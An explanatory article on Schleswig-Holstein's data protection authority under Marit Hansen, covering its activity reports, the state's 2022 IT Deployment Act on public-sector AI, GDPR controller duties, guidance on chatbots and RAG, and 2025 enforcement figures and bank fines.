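# Marit Hansen's activity reports and the supervision of public-sector AI in Schleswig-Holstein

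## The data protection authority in Kiel and its powers over public bodies

Marit Hansen is a German computer scientist who became data protection commissioner of Schleswig-Holstein, Germany's northernmost state, in 2015. The commissioner heads the Unabhängiges Landeszentrum für Datenschutz (ULD), the independent authority in Kiel that checks how public offices and private firms in the state handle personal data. The ULD submits an activity report to the state parliament, the Landtag, each year. An office that uses AI on files about people is processing personal data, so these reports also cover the introduction of AI in the state's administration, including what the ULD advised, which bills it commented on and where it intervened.

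### The commissioner and the reports

The state parliament elects the commissioner. Hansen's predecessor, Thilo Weichert, was nationally known and had many critics. In a farewell speech on 3 September 2015, published by the ULD (2015), the state premier Torsten Albig told him that his job was to keep data protection high on the political agenda, even though this annoyed people. According to the Schleswig-Holsteinischer Landtag's *Wahl der Landesbeauftragten für den Datenschutz* (2015), the Social Democrats, the Greens, the Pirates and the SSW, the party of the Danish and Frisian minorities, nominated Hansen in July 2015. The Landtag's 2020 document of the same title shows that the Christian Democrats and the Free Democrats also backed her second nomination.

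Under section 17(1) of the state data protection act of May 2018, which Schleswig-Holstein cites on its transparency portal, the commissioner heads the ULD and is personally the supervisory authority that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires. The GDPR is the EU's data protection law and has applied since May 2018.

The ULD's most recent activity report, *Tätigkeitsbericht 2026* (2026), is the 44th in the series. It is named for its year of publication but covers 2025, with an editorial deadline of 31 December. The ULD published it on 16 April 2026, according to MLex's *Schleswig-Holstein sees 40% increase in reports of data offenses* (2026). It is Landtag paper 20/4234, where 20 is the electoral term. The 43rd report, *Tätigkeitsbericht 2025* (2025), covers 2024 and is Landtag paper 20/2985. The ULD presented it on 9 April 2025.

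The 2026 report has thirteen chapters, most of them on a field such as public administration, business, technology or access to official information, for which Hansen was also commissioner. The ULD numbers each entry and uses the numbers to refer back to older reports, so a reader can follow an unresolved complaint across several years. Some entries end with a box headed "Was ist zu tun?" ("What needs to be done?"). Hansen writes in her preface that the report covers some of the big themes and many small examples from daily work. The authority therefore chose which parts of its own work to include, so the absence of a case proves little, except in the statistics chapter.

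### Who answers for an AI system in a public office

The GDPR places most of its duties on the controller, the body that decides why and how to process personal data. A town that uses a language model to sort letters from residents is the controller for that sorting, even though a software company built the model.

Under the accountability rule in Article 5(2), the controller must follow the principles of data protection, such as using data only for a set purpose, and be able to prove that it does. Article 24 requires it to take technical and organisational measures that fit the risk and to keep them up to date. An office whose staff draft official letters with an AI assistant would need records of which personal data they may enter, on what legal basis, and who checks the draft before it goes out.

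Article 25 requires data protection by design and by default, which means building in safeguards when choosing the system and setting it to use no more data than the task needs. A youth welfare office could meet part of this duty by having its summarising tool remove children's names before the text reaches the model.

Article 35 also requires a data protection impact assessment for processing that is likely to put people at high risk. Before the processing starts, the controller must describe it, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to the people concerned and set out countermeasures. For example, a district that wanted to use software to flag suspicious benefit claims would first have to work out what would happen to a family flagged by mistake. If a high risk remains that the controller cannot reduce, Article 36 requires it to consult the supervisory authority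 before processing begins.

An office that buys its system keeps these responsibilities. The ULD points out that controllers cannot delegate their responsibility, as the German word for controller, *Verantwortlicher* ("responsible party"), already suggests. The office's data protection officer checks and advises, but the organisation and its management remain responsible for carrying out the rules. Every public body must have such an officer. Germany's federal and state governments plan to relax this duty only for private companies, which must meet the same requirements even without an officer.

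As the ULD explains, the GDPR does not bind the makers of products. Under a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, they are only to be "encouraged" to consider data protection. A supplier that also hosts the system and handles the data on a public body's behalf is a processor, and processors do have duties of their own. Certification does not close the gap, because the GDPR provides it for processing operations but not for the products used in them. A small municipality therefore has to prove that a system is lawful when only its maker knows well how it works. The ULD thinks that support from manufacturers and more standardisation would have kept controllers from feeling that each had to work everything out from scratch.

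In her preface, Hansen addresses this dependence by arguing for digital sovereignty, a public body's ability to choose, change and control its IT without relying on a single supplier. She praises the state government's open-source strategy as a step towards it. Digital sovereignty also matters for accountability, because a public body can hardly answer for software that it can neither inspect nor replace.

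### Advice before launch, enforcement afterwards

The ULD both enforces the GDPR against public bodies and advises them, and these roles are in tension. Article 57(1)(c) requires supervisory authorities to advise parliament, government and other institutions on legislative and administrative measures. The ULD interprets "other institutions" broadly, to include municipalities, districts, and public-law corporations, foundations and institutions under state supervision. Legislative measures are statutes and ordinances. An administrative measure might be a ministry's instruction to a subordinate office on how to handle personal data. The ULD's advice can also cover how an office organises its procedures when it digitises them.

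While an office is still planning a system, the ULD can explain the legal framework, suggest wording for contracts and forms, and point out simpler ways to achieve the same goal. If someone complains about a system already in use and it turns out to break the rules, the ULD writes that it can advise only to a limited extent or not at all, and must monitor and enforce, as EU law requires. An office considering buying an AI system therefore has a strong reason to consult the ULD before signing a contract.

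A public body that asks the ULD for advice shows its plans to the authority that may later investigate it, and the ULD may find it harder to condemn a system it has advised on. The ULD lists independence among its standards for advice, along with expertise and an open atmosphere, but does not directly address this conflict. Under the law, the controller remains responsible whatever advice it received, which partly addresses the problem.

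Before the GDPR took effect, the ULD told controllers that they would have to change little, because the new rules resembled the old ones. It now calls that advice too optimistic, since evidently not every company had been looking after data protection under the old rules.

When advice has failed or nobody sought it, the ULD uses its powers under Article 58 of the GDPR. It can demand information and get access to premises and data. It can warn an office that planned processing is likely to break the law, or reprimand it for processing that already has. It can also order the office to make a system comply with the law, and restrict or ban the processing.

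Article 83(7) of the GDPR lets each member state decide whether, and how far, authorities may fine public bodies. Germany's federal data protection act rules out fines on federal authorities. For Schleswig-Holstein's own offices, the relevant provision is section 19 of the state act, which the table of contents in a 2018 paper of the Schleswig-Holsteinischer Landtag lists under fines and criminal provisions. Practice in the state appears to match the federal rule. The ULD puts its 2026 entries on fines in the chapter on business, and the two cases there concern the analysis of customer data for advertising and a doctor who disclosed patient data in a reply to an online review. This doesn't show that the ULD lacks the power to fine public bodies, because an authority that could fine a town hall but never saw cause to would leave the same record. A fine would only move money from one public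 budget to another, whereas an order to switch a system off would affect the work the office wants to do. The GDPR provides for such orders against both public and private controllers.

Some fields, including telecommunications, fall under federal supervision rather than the ULD's. A separate part of the state act, which implements a 2016 EU directive, covers the police and others who process data to prevent or prosecute crime, so the GDPR powers just described do not automatically apply to police software.

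The ULD may not supervise courts when they act judicially. The bodies within the justice system that should do so do not exist yet, so complaints about judicial data processing still go unexamined. One complainant sued to make the ULD examine such a case. In June 2024 the state's administrative court held that creating this oversight was a task for the legislature. The ULD had been pointing out the gap since soon after the GDPR took effect.

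Since September 2025 the ULD has also overseen personal data from connected products under the EU's Data Act. In October 2025 it began overseeing the targeting of online political advertising, where advertisers may have to disclose their use of AI. When the 2026 report went to press, it was still undecided who would supervise the EU's AI Act in the state, but the ULD was responsible for personal data in AI systems either way.

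### The figures for 2025

The ULD counts its cases by type and, for complaints and new audits, by whether they concern a public or private body. The numbers cover all of data protection, from video cameras in allotment gardens to misdirected medical letters. The ULD does not count AI cases separately.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Written complaints received | 1,628 | 2,276 |
| Passed on to other authorities | 301 | 437 |
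| Handled, against companies and other private bodies | 1,087 | 1,498 |
| Handled, against public authorities | 240 | 341 |
| Consultations | 443 | 576 |
| Reported data breaches | 602 | 775 |
| New audits without a complaint, public sector | 10 | 1 |
| New audits without a complaint, private sector | 12 | 1 |
| Warnings | 29 | 35 |
| Reprimands | 7 | 9 |
| Orders to change or restrict processing | 2 | 0 |
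| Fines | 3 | 5 |
| New legislative projects with ULD involvement | 18 | 25 |

Complaints rose by almost 40 percent in a year, after a rise of 21 percent the year before. The ULD attributes this to greater awareness of data protection and suspects that AI also contributed. Some complainants apparently take advice from the AI built into search engines, and anyone can have a language model write the complaint. Public authorities drew about 18 percent of the complaints that the ULD handled itself, the same share as in 2024. Complaints about them therefore grew roughly in line with the rest, which doesn't suggest that authorities became worse at data protection than firms.

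The number of audits matters more for AI. The ULD opened ten public-sector audits without a prior complaint in 2024 and only one in 2025. It does not explain the drop, but many audits from the previous year were still running, and a small authority handling 40 percent more complaints has an obvious reason to start fewer. With so few new audits of its own, the ULD relies largely on complaints, breach reports and requests for advice. People whose applications an AI system has sorted or summarised may never learn of it, and so have no reason to complain. Breach reports depend on the controller's honesty, and the ULD assumes that many cases go unreported, either out of ignorance or because the controller believes the mishap will not come out. Requests for advice probably come from the more careful offices.

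The ULD took few measures relative to the number of complaints. Warnings were the most common, at 35. Under the GDPR, a warning concerns processing that has not yet happened, which is consistent with the ULD's preference for stepping in early. The five fines totalled more than €280,000. The ULD does not count warnings and reprimands separately for public and private recipients, so it is impossible to tell from the figures how often it used either against a public authority.

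The ULD says that ministries and parliamentary committees largely involve it when a state bill touches on data protection. The count of 25 projects measures how often somebody asked for its opinion, but not how often that opinion changed a bill. There is some reason to doubt that it often did, because parliament passed no revision in 2025 of the state data protection act, the law the ULD works under, although the ULD had already reported what it thought needed changing. Part of the delay arose because the federal governing coalition ended early, which held up a federal act that the state wanted to take into account.

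### The end of Hansen's term

Hansen's term was due to end in September 2026, and she asked parliament to fix a defect in the law that set up the ULD before then. The law provides for a six-month transition after a commissioner's term ends. If no successor is in place when the transition ends, the ULD warns, neither the former commissioner nor the deputy has the right to run the authority. Since the commissioner is the supervisory authority in law, it would then be unclear whether anyone was entitled to issue a warning or order an office to stop using a system.

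The six months counted from September 2026 end in March 2027. The state's electoral term ends that same spring, which is an inconvenient time for parliament to settle either the statute or the post.

ntv's *Ambrock soll Landes-Datenschutzbeauftragter werden* (30 September 2026) named Ambrock as the intended next commissioner, who had not yet taken office. Filling the post requires a vote of the Landtag. If the new commissioner takes office before the transition ends, the gap in the founding law will cause no harm this time, but it will remain for the next change of commissioner unless parliament closes it.

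## From demands for transparent algorithms to a state law on AI, 2015 to 2022

When Hansen took office in 2015, Schleswig-Holstein had no statute specifically on AI in public offices. In the years that followed, the ULD and its counterparts elsewhere in Germany asked public bodies to explain their algorithms and take responsibility for them. The state's first such statute, the IT Deployment Act (IT-Einsatz-Gesetz, ITEG) of 2022, turned several of these requests into legal duties.

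### What the commissioners asked for

The 37th activity report, the ULD's *Tätigkeitsbericht 2019* (2019), covers 2017 and 2018 and has a separate entry on algorithms and AI (2.2.3). According to another passage (1.1), the GDPR placed no duties on manufacturers, so controllers had to chase them for the information they needed to document their processing and assess its risks. Few products had data protection built in, and although demand from buyers might change this in the long run, the ULD considered the situation unsatisfactory.

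As the state's information commissioner, Hansen belonged to the conference of Germany's freedom of information commissioners, the IFK. After a workshop on 6 September 2018, the conference adopted a position paper on algorithms in public administration. The commissioners wanted public bodies to publish which kinds of data go into and come out of an automated procedure, how the procedure weighs them, and how its results can affect people.

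The Data Protection Conference (DSK), the joint body of Germany's federal and state data protection authorities, followed in April 2019 with the Hambach Declaration, which set seven requirements for AI. AI systems must not turn people into objects. They must serve constitutionally legitimate purposes and must not override the rule that data be used only for the purpose for which they were collected. They must be transparent and explainable, avoid discrimination and use as little personal data as possible. They also need someone responsible for them, and technical and organisational standards.

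Neither paper was binding on public offices. The ULD belonged to both conferences, but it is hard to tell how much it contributed to either text. Schleswig-Holstein took the chair of a working group at the 2018 meeting, but that group was to revise a different draft.

Hansen also sat on the federal government's Data Ethics Commission. She recounts in *Die Empfehlungen der Datenethikkommission* that the coalition agreement of early 2018 called for such a commission to propose a framework for data policy, algorithms and AI within a year. In October 2019 the commission recommended regulating algorithmic systems according to how much harm they could do, on a five-level scale, but Schleswig-Holstein later chose a different criterion.

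By 2021 the ULD was advising the state on its own plans. Hansen sat on an advisory board called "KI@Gesellschaft" ("AI and society"), according to the ULD's 40th report, *Tätigkeitsbericht 2022* (2022) (1.3). The report has entries on AI in the state (6.1.2) and on the bill that contained the ITEG (6.1.4). In her preface Hansen warned against digitalising blindly, because IT systems had often become too complex for their users to control the risks. Reports of data breaches had risen by 60 percent in a year, from 406 to 649, and many concerned poorly protected systems.

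### The state's AI strategy and the case for a law

Schleswig-Holstein's state government began work on an AI strategy in 2019. It brought the state's universities and research institutes together in February, and at a conference in March, more than 250 people from business, research, administration and civil society discussed the use of AI. The second version of the strategy, from 2021, listed about 45 million euros in state funds for AI projects.

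In a key-points paper, the state government of Schleswig-Holstein called on public bodies to adopt new technologies, including AI, and to create a reliable legal framework for them. The first draft of the ITEG followed in June 2021 from the ministry of Jan Philipp Albrecht, who had earlier steered the GDPR through the European Parliament. The ITEG was one article in a larger Digitalisation Act that also covered electronic files and open data.

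In the reasons for its *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Förderung der Digitalisierung und Bereitstellung von offenen Daten* (2021), the Schleswig-Holstein state government conceded that the administration was already using some largely automated procedures without specific legal limits. It worried that prejudices in training data would carry over into decisions, and that a system that changes as it learns could have unforeseeable effects. It argued that the principles for using AI had been discussed enough, but that nobody in Germany had yet written them into a statute of this kind. It took the principles, including human oversight, transparency, non-discrimination and accountability, from its own AI strategy.

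### What the act covers and forbids

The final wording appears in the Schleswig-Holsteinischer Landtag's *Bericht und Beschlussempfehlung des Umwelt-, Agrar- und Digitalisierungsausschusses* (2022). The act applies to what public bodies in the state do under public law, such as issuing permits or paying benefits. Within that field, data-driven technology is lawful in principle unless another law provides otherwise. Section 2 rules out four uses:

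- using direct force against a person's life or physical integrity;
- processing personal data to judge someone's personality, work performance, resilience or cognitive or emotional abilities, or to forecast whether individuals or groups will commit crimes;
- identifying people en masse by biometric features at assemblies or events;
- issuing an administrative act where the authority has discretion or room for its own assessment.

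If an office breaks one of the bans, it may not use any information the system produced, and an administrative act that it issued is void. An administrative act is a binding decision in an individual case, such as a benefit notice or a building permit. The sanction is severe because German law normally treats a flawed decision as effective until an authority or court sets it aside, whereas a void one has no effect from the start.

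The ban on using AI for discretionary decisions affects everyday administration the most, and the Weizenbaum Institute, a publicly funded research institute in Berlin that studies digital society, objected to it. Müller, Keiner and colleagues (2021) reviewed the bill for the institute at the parliamentary committee's request, in *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf des Digitalisierungsgesetzes der Landesregierung Schleswig-Holstein, Drucksache 19/3267*. They thought AI could save a good deal of money in paying benefits and that the risks there did not justify a blanket ban. But the law gives officials discretion so that somebody can consider the particular case, and a system that reproduces patterns from past cases is badly suited to that.

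Section 4 makes the public body that uses a system responsible for its use and consequences, much as the GDPR does with the controller. Bodies that use the same technology are jointly responsible and must agree openly on who fulfils which duty. Taken literally, this would make all districts that buy the same product jointly responsible. An office that brings in an outside company must guarantee that the company meets the act's conditions and write the company's duties into a contract. That gives offices a reason to demand the information that the ULD had criticised as missing in 2019, although the section puts no direct duty on the maker.

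### Three levels of automation

The act sorts systems into levels by how much they do without human involvement. The level determines how strictly the office must control the system and what rights people have against its decisions.

| Level | What the system does | Notice about the system missing or incomplete | Right to human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, assistance | Selects and ranks information; an employee decides whether to use it and whether to accept the result | Does not make the decision void | No |
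| 2, delegation | Works permanently on a task without an employee starting it each time; can decide alone in foreseeable situations | Written or electronic decision is void | Yes |
| 3, autonomous decision | Solves problems alone and can decide without human help even in unforeseen situations | Written or electronic decision is void | Yes |

The office itself assigns the level and records it in a separate declaration. Müller and colleagues saw a conflict of interest here, because a higher level means more work for the office. An office might honestly call its system an assistant even though its employees accept every suggestion without checking, which really makes it a level 2 system. This is a serious weakness, because people lose the right to human review at level 1.

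They also objected to classifying systems by the three levels, because an assistant trained on discriminatory data can do more damage than a level 2 chatbot that answers general questions. They proposed that a new AI supervisory authority classify each system by the risks of its actual use before an office put it into service. The Data Ethics Commission had similarly chosen potential harm as its measure. The legislature kept the three levels and created no such authority. Each office regularly checks whether its own use complies with the act, and the ULD supervises the processing of personal data as before. In 2017 and 2018 the ULD had 32 posts for all its work, so classifying every system in the state would have required more staff.

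Human control applies at every level. The office must name a contact person and be able at any time to attribute every decision that matters for the procedure to an employee. At level 3, an employee may therefore have to answer for a decision that no person made. Employees can change decisions that a system has made or largely prepared.

An employee must also take over a task when an applicant points to weighty circumstances against automated processing, when somebody reports a problem, when the system fails technically, or when it works within its settings but gives results that do not serve its purpose. The office needs a procedure for switching the system off and continuing by hand in these cases. The higher the level, the more the office must do to keep the system under control, for example by training staff and making the system's decisions traceable. If somebody tampers with the system,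 the office must be able to restore a working version or correct its behaviour with new parameters.

### Disclosure, risk assessment and the right to a human decision

Section 6 requires an authority to disclose the algorithm and the data behind it, and to describe in plain language how the system works and reaches its results. The authority may withhold the algorithm to protect personal data, other people's rights or a public interest in secrecy, but must then give the reason. These rules come close to what the information commissioners had demanded in 2018. Müller and colleagues expected that there would be little to publish, because most systems would be third-party software trained on personal data.

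People must be told before they use a chatbot that they are not dealing with a human, and they must have another way to reach one. Decisions carry a notice that discloses the algorithm and explains how far the office used the system and at what level. At levels 2 and 3, the notice also explains the right to human review. If a supplier insists on secrecy, disclosing the algorithm might violate the supplier's rights, but an incomplete notice makes the decision void. Müller and colleagues pointed out that when an authority makes a comparable mistake in ordinary procedure, by forgetting to hear the person concerned, it can usually correct this later.

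Under Section 8, public bodies may train systems on personal data only if effective training would otherwise take disproportionate effort. The data must come from the task for which the body is training the system, and the body must pseudonymise them unless that would defeat the purpose. It must also ensure that the data are valid and non-discriminatory, and document at least their source, supplier, context and time of collection. The section limits such training because people who once applied for a permit, for example, did not supply their data to train software.

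The office must carry out a data protection impact assessment before it first trains or uses a system, even where the GDPR alone would not require one. For systems without personal data, the act requires a "technology impact assessment" but does not specify its contents. Müller and colleagues suggested that it cover, among other things, the reasons for choosing the technology, the legal interests it affects and how those interests weigh against the expected benefits.

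The act's most unusual provision is the "KI-Rüge" (AI objection) in section 12. Anyone who receives a decision based on a level 2 or 3 system can demand, within one month, that a person review it. The objection is free and requires no justification. An administrative act then counts as never announced, and only a human may issue a new one. That person must also check any preparatory information the system processed. The AI objection is no longer available once somebody has filed another formal legal remedy.

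Müller and colleagues urged the legislature to reconsider, warning that if enough people objected, offices would have to redo even simple and obvious decisions by hand, and the software would create work instead of saving it. They would have preferred a rule that only suspended the decision until a person had reviewed it. Their technical criticism, that an objection can hurt the person who makes it, is stronger. If someone has received part of what she asked for and objects to get the rest, the existing decision immediately loses its effect. As Müller and colleagues read the act, the new decision does not apply retroactively to cover the gap.

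### From the first draft to the committee version

The first draft used the term "independently self-developing, data-based information technologies". In September 2021 the Landesregierung Schleswig-Holstein's bill of the same title (2021) replaced this with "data-driven information technologies" and added a broad definition in section 1, which covers automated procedures that independently compare or interpret data to solve complex tasks. Müller and colleagues objected that an ordinary Excel table could meet this definition. They recommended the term partly or fully automated algorithmic decision systems, which was already in use in the debate on regulating AI.

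Section 3 kept the older idea, defining the technology as one that further develops the parameters of its decision-making without active intervention. The two definitions do not fit together well, because a language model that stays the same while an office uses it might meet the first but not the second.

The bill also made the AI objection harder to use. The first draft accepted an objection in text form, which in German law includes an ordinary email. The bill required a written objection, a formal electronic one or a statement recorded at the office.

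Another change concerned the use of AI to undo protective measures. The draft had referred to decrypting data and otherwise reversing measures that protect confidentiality. The bill also named anonymisation and pseudonymisation, and allowed their reversal only where the office could lawfully collect or process the data anyway. The change may have come from the ULD, since a data protection authority would ask for this kind of amendment, but that is a guess.

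Parliament referred the bill to its committees on 23 September 2021. The ULD and Bitkom, the association of Germany's digital industry, both commented on it. Bitkom welcomed the plans for digital administration in its statement of 26 November, *Gesetz zur Förderung der Digitalisierung und Bereitstellung von offenen Daten* (2021). It asked for a progress report every two years and an enforceable claim to open data, but did not object to any specific provision of the ITEG. The detailed criticism of the AI rules thus came from researchers rather than from the companies that might sell such systems.

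The committee made one substantive change to the ITEG. Under the bill, any circumstances that weighed against automated processing could oblige an employee to take over a case. Müller and colleagues had found this too broad and proposed "particularly serious circumstances". The committee chose "weighty" circumstances. It did not change the frequent use of voidness, the AI objection, the self-assigned levels or the lack of a supervisory authority. Any requests the ULD made at this stage therefore cannot have changed the AI rules much.

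The Christian Democrats, Greens and Free Democrats voted for the bill in committee, while the Social Democrats and the SSW abstained. Parliament passed the act in 2022. It requires the government to review the act's effects with scientific support and report to parliament within four years, by 2026. In March 2026, the Landesregierung Schleswig-Holstein's *Gesetz zur Beschleunigung der Digitalisierung* (2026), a bill to revise the state's digital administration law, still listed the ITEG as part of the state's legal framework.

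### A benefits office that wants to pre-sort applications

Suppose a benefits office wants to use software trained on old cases to sort new applications as complete, incomplete or needing closer examination. The act applies because paying benefits falls under public law.

The office first has to check the act's bans. Sorting applications by missing documents is harmless. Scoring an applicant's mental resilience is forbidden, and scoring the likelihood of fraud is at least risky, because benefit fraud is a crime and the act bans forecasts of criminality. If the benefit is discretionary, the software may not issue the decision. It can probably still sort the files as long as a clerk reads them, because if clerks reject a whole pile unread, the software has in effect made the decision.

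As the responsible body, the office needs a contract that binds the software company to the act's conditions, and an agreement with any other office that uses the same product.

The office then chooses the level. Software that sorts every incoming application without a clerk starting it belongs at level 2. If a clerk opened each file and asked for a suggestion, it would belong at level 1. The office records its choice and sets up a way to switch the software off. For instance, an applicant may write that she has just separated from her husband and that the income data in her file are misleading. If the office considers this a serious reason, a clerk takes over.

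The office then publishes the algorithm or its reason for withholding it, and explains in plain words how the algorithm sorts applications. It names a contact person and makes sure it can attribute each decision to an employee.

Old applications for the same benefit are suitable training data if the office cannot, with reasonable effort, train the software effectively without them. The office pseudonymises them and looks for patterns it does not want to repeat. If clerks used to query applications from people with foreign names more often than others, the software would learn to do the same. The impact assessment appears only in section 9 of the act, but the office must complete it before training starts. Depending on the result, it may have to consult the ULD first.

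Once the software is running, every benefit notice must mention it. The act voids any written decision that an office issued "with the help of" a level 2 system without saying so, and that wording easily covers pre-sorting. Applicants have the right to an AI objection only if the decision was "based on" the system. A clerk who has read the whole file could argue that she based the refusal on her own judgement, while the applicant could answer that the sorting determined how closely she read it.

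If the objection is admissible, a clerk must decide again and also check the sorting. If the office forgot the notice, there is no valid decision to object to. The same applies to approvals, so a family could find that the notice granting its benefit never took effect.

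## Advice, audits and fines as AI entered offices and firms, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT for free in November 2022, the same year Schleswig-Holstein passed its IT Deployment Act. Many public offices and companies soon explored how they could use it. Before the ULD could tell them whether using it was lawful, it needed to know how the chatbot handled personal data.

### The questions to OpenAI

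The ULD chaired the Data Protection Conference in 2023. That April, the conference's AI task force sent OpenAI just over 40 questions about basic legal points, technical problems and how people could exercise their rights. According to the ULD's *Tätigkeitsbericht 2024* (2024), OpenAI's answers that summer were not enough for a legal assessment. In October the authorities sent 79 more questions, mainly about people's rights and sensitive data such as health data. They were also interested in OpenAI's precautions during training, because that is when a developer decides whether a model learns from personal data.

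Neither of the ULD's next two reports has a separate entry on the inquiry. The Thuringian data protection authority's *7. Tätigkeitsbericht zum Datenschutz nach der DS-GVO 2024* (TLfDI, 2025) lists an interim report by a ChatGPT task force, which suggests that regulators were still examining the chatbot in 2024.

The ULD advised offices to examine each planned use of AI closely, to keep checking as the systems changed, and to start with uses that involve no personal data.

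As a rule of thumb, the ULD also said that the harder it is for the recipient to check an answer, the more accurate the system must be. Someone using an image generator picks the best of several pictures, but someone who asks a chatbot about a deadline in an administrative procedure probably doesn't know the deadline and can't spot a mistake. The chatbots of 2023 didn't indicate how reliable their answers were. When challenged, they sometimes invented further details, and sometimes apologised and claimed the opposite, which could also be wrong. The ULD wanted developers to let their systems reply that no answer was possible.

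Public employees can now use tools made for administration, such as LLMoin, a text assistant from Dataport, which provides IT for several northern German states. Under the ULD's rule, it is fairly safe for a clerk to have such a tool shorten a letter she has read, but riskier to have it translate the letter into a language she doesn't speak.

### Personal data inside the models

In 2024 regulators in Germany and elsewhere in Europe debated whether a trained language model itself contains personal data. If it does, the GDPR applies to the model as well as to what employees type into it. The ULD concluded that nobody can say in general that models contain no personal data. When developers train a model on personal data, information about people remains in it, and researchers have shown that training data can be extracted. Alignment, meaning techniques that make a model follow set rules, does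 not reliably prevent extraction.

An office must therefore observe data protection law even if it intends to use a model without personal data. This complicates the ULD's earlier advice, because the model may still hold data about people when an employee enters none, for example when asking a chatbot to write a notice about the swimming pool's opening hours. The ULD points out that a model always runs inside a larger system, where filters can reduce the risk and may make lawful use possible. To judge that risk, the office needs information about the training data and the model's internal processes, which often only the provider has.

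The European Data Protection Board, the joint body of the EU's data protection authorities, took a similar view in December 2024, after the Irish authority asked for its opinion. It said that whether a model is anonymous must be judged case by case, partly by whether users can extract personal data through their queries. If a developer trained a model unlawfully, later use of the model can also be unlawful, even by a town that has never dealt with the developer, unless the developer has demonstrably anonymised it.

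### How advice reaches the administration

The ULD attends the conference of the state's IT officers as a guest, where the ministries and the state's central IT management discuss current and planned projects. It also takes part in the officers' annual two-day workshop in Sankelmark, and in September 2025 it rejoined the working group on information security, again as a guest. This lets it raise objections while plans can still change, but it does not make the decisions.

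The ULD's main partner for work with towns and districts is ITV.SH, the municipal IT association, which tries out online services for them. The ULD helps ITV.SH write model documents on information security and works with it on the documentation of online services. They try to describe the parts that are the same everywhere only once, so that each town just adds its own software and service providers. The towns remain responsible for the cases they process. The same division of work would suit an AI assistant that many towns buy.

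The ULD also holds open sessions on AI called "Frag' für 'nen Freund" ("Asking for a friend"). It held the first in November 2024 and four more in 2025. Organisations had feared that asking a question might trigger an investigation or delay their project, so the ULD promised that participants could ask without negative consequences. In a ULD (2025) press release, Hansen said the sessions were aimed particularly at small companies with innovative ideas, but public authorities attend too.

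Participants often ask how to connect a self-hosted or supplier-run language model, how much training in AI their staff need, and whether they may train AI on data they already hold. The ULD notes that reusing data collected for another purpose is also a problem without AI, for instance when an office teaches new employees with real cases. Its report lists the questions but not the answers, so it is less useful to people who did not attend.

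### An audit guide for AI

In 2023 the ULD and the state audit office's IT auditors took part in a working group of municipal auditors, which began to discuss criteria for auditing AI in public administration. By 2025 the audit office was working with the ULD on a guide to auditing AI systems that combines the GDPR, the EU's AI Act and recognised criteria for trustworthy AI. The ULD started few audits of its own in 2025, so it would help if other auditors also asked about data protection.

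Under the guide, an auditor must first check whether an application is an AI system as defined in the AI Act. To qualify, it must be an automated, machine-based system that pursues goals, draws inferences and produces predictions, decisions, recommendations or content. It also needs a minimum of autonomy but does not have to adapt while in use, so a language model that never changes after its release counts. A spreadsheet that only adds up columns would not qualify.

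The guide then connects the system's risk level with several protection goals. Confidentiality, integrity and availability are familiar from IT security. The guide adds the ability to intervene, for example to correct or stop the system, and unlinkability, which means that nobody should be able to combine data collected for different purposes. The guide comes from an audit office, so it also lists effectiveness and economy. An assistant could protect personal data very well and still do badly in an audit because it saved no work. The guide also covers fairness, transparency and human control.

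A section on liability covers who is responsible for a system, who is liable for damage and what records an office should keep. If a chatbot gives a resident the wrong deadline and she loses a benefit, these records would have to show what the chatbot told her and who was in charge of it.

The guide covers a system's life cycle, from design and development through introduction and operation to monitoring and further development. An audit only at launch would miss a fault introduced by a later update. The guide includes a catalogue of sample questions, but it prescribes no detailed measures and does not claim to be complete. The ULD expected the work to be finished in spring 2026.

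### Guidance on RAG and technical measures

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) lets a language model answer from a chosen collection of documents. The system searches the collection for passages relevant to the question and passes them to the model, which uses them to write its answer. This lets an organisation add its own knowledge without retraining the model, and employees can check the answer against the passages.

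The Data Protection Conference published guidance on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) in 2025. The ULD helped write it, contributing advice on transparency, people's rights, keeping data to their original purpose and using no more data than necessary. With RAG, an office can delete a document from the collection the system searches, which is easier than removing what a model has learned in training. But the model's own training data remain a problem. The ULD has asked for criticism of the guidance, which may need revising as the technology develops.

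A second paper from 2025, 28 pages long, recommends technical and organisational measures for the design, development, introduction and operation of AI systems. For each phase, it applies seven protection goals from the Standard Data Protection Model, the German authorities' method for audits and advice. These are the five data protection goals named in the audit guide, plus transparency and data minimisation. The paper addresses manufacturers as well as operators because many development teams had asked for help. Manufacturers are free to ignore it, but a public body can write its recommendations into a purchase contract.

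The ULD's IT laboratory says that AI weakens some common safeguards. It can partly reverse black bars over eyes, pixelation and voice distortion, with results that are inexact but good enough to recognise someone. AI also makes it easier to link anonymised or pseudonymised data with other sources and work out whom they concern, which lawmakers in past decades assumed would take great effort. The laboratory gives no test results for these claims, but an office would still be unwise to assume that deleting names makes its files harmless.

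### A town hall that adds an assistant to its files

Suppose a town hall wants a RAG assistant that answers employees' questions from its files. A clerk in the building department could ask what the town agreed with the owner of a house about parking spaces and receive a short answer with links to the letters.

The town first decides which files the assistant needs. For this question the building files are enough. If the town also loaded its welfare files, the clerk might learn that the owner had once applied for benefits. The town collected that information for a different purpose, so it sets up a separate set of files for each department and limits searches according to existing access rights. It also carries out the impact assessment that the state's IT Deployment Act requires.

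Next the town decides where to run the system. It would need a data-processing contract with any outside provider. Some providers offer "confidential cloud computing", which is meant to prevent even the cloud operator from reading the data. The Data Protection Conference's technical experts found that this greatly reduces the number of people with access, but offers only limited protection against an attacker who controls the hardware, the software and the encryption keys. The town also asks the provider what data the model was trained on and records the reply.

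The state data protection act requires the town to test and formally approve the system before using it. A tester logs in as a building clerk and tries to open a welfare file. The ULD recommends this kind of test after seeing many data breaches, because access settings do not always work as administrators expect. Employees also learn to open the original letter before relying on an answer, because the model might have summarised the owner's request as if the town had agreed to it.

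Once the assistant is running, the town has to delete expired files from the search index as well as from the filing system. Stored questions and answers may also contain personal data, so the town needs a deletion date for them and must search them when a resident asks what data it holds about her. If an update gives the building department access to welfare files, the town may have to report a data breach to the ULD.

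The town needs to document all this. The ULD provides templates that divide the documentation into modules and record each fact in only one place. When the supplier replaces the language model, the town can update the relevant module without rewriting everything.

### Fines for three banks

In 2025 the ULD fined three banks in Schleswig-Holstein a total of more than €250,000, which made up most of the fines it imposed that year by value. The banks had given an outside company several thousand customer records so that it could develop models for analysis and prediction. The company analysed payments, basic customer data and information about the areas where customers lived to find out who was likely to be interested in which products. The banks planned to use the results for targeted advertising.

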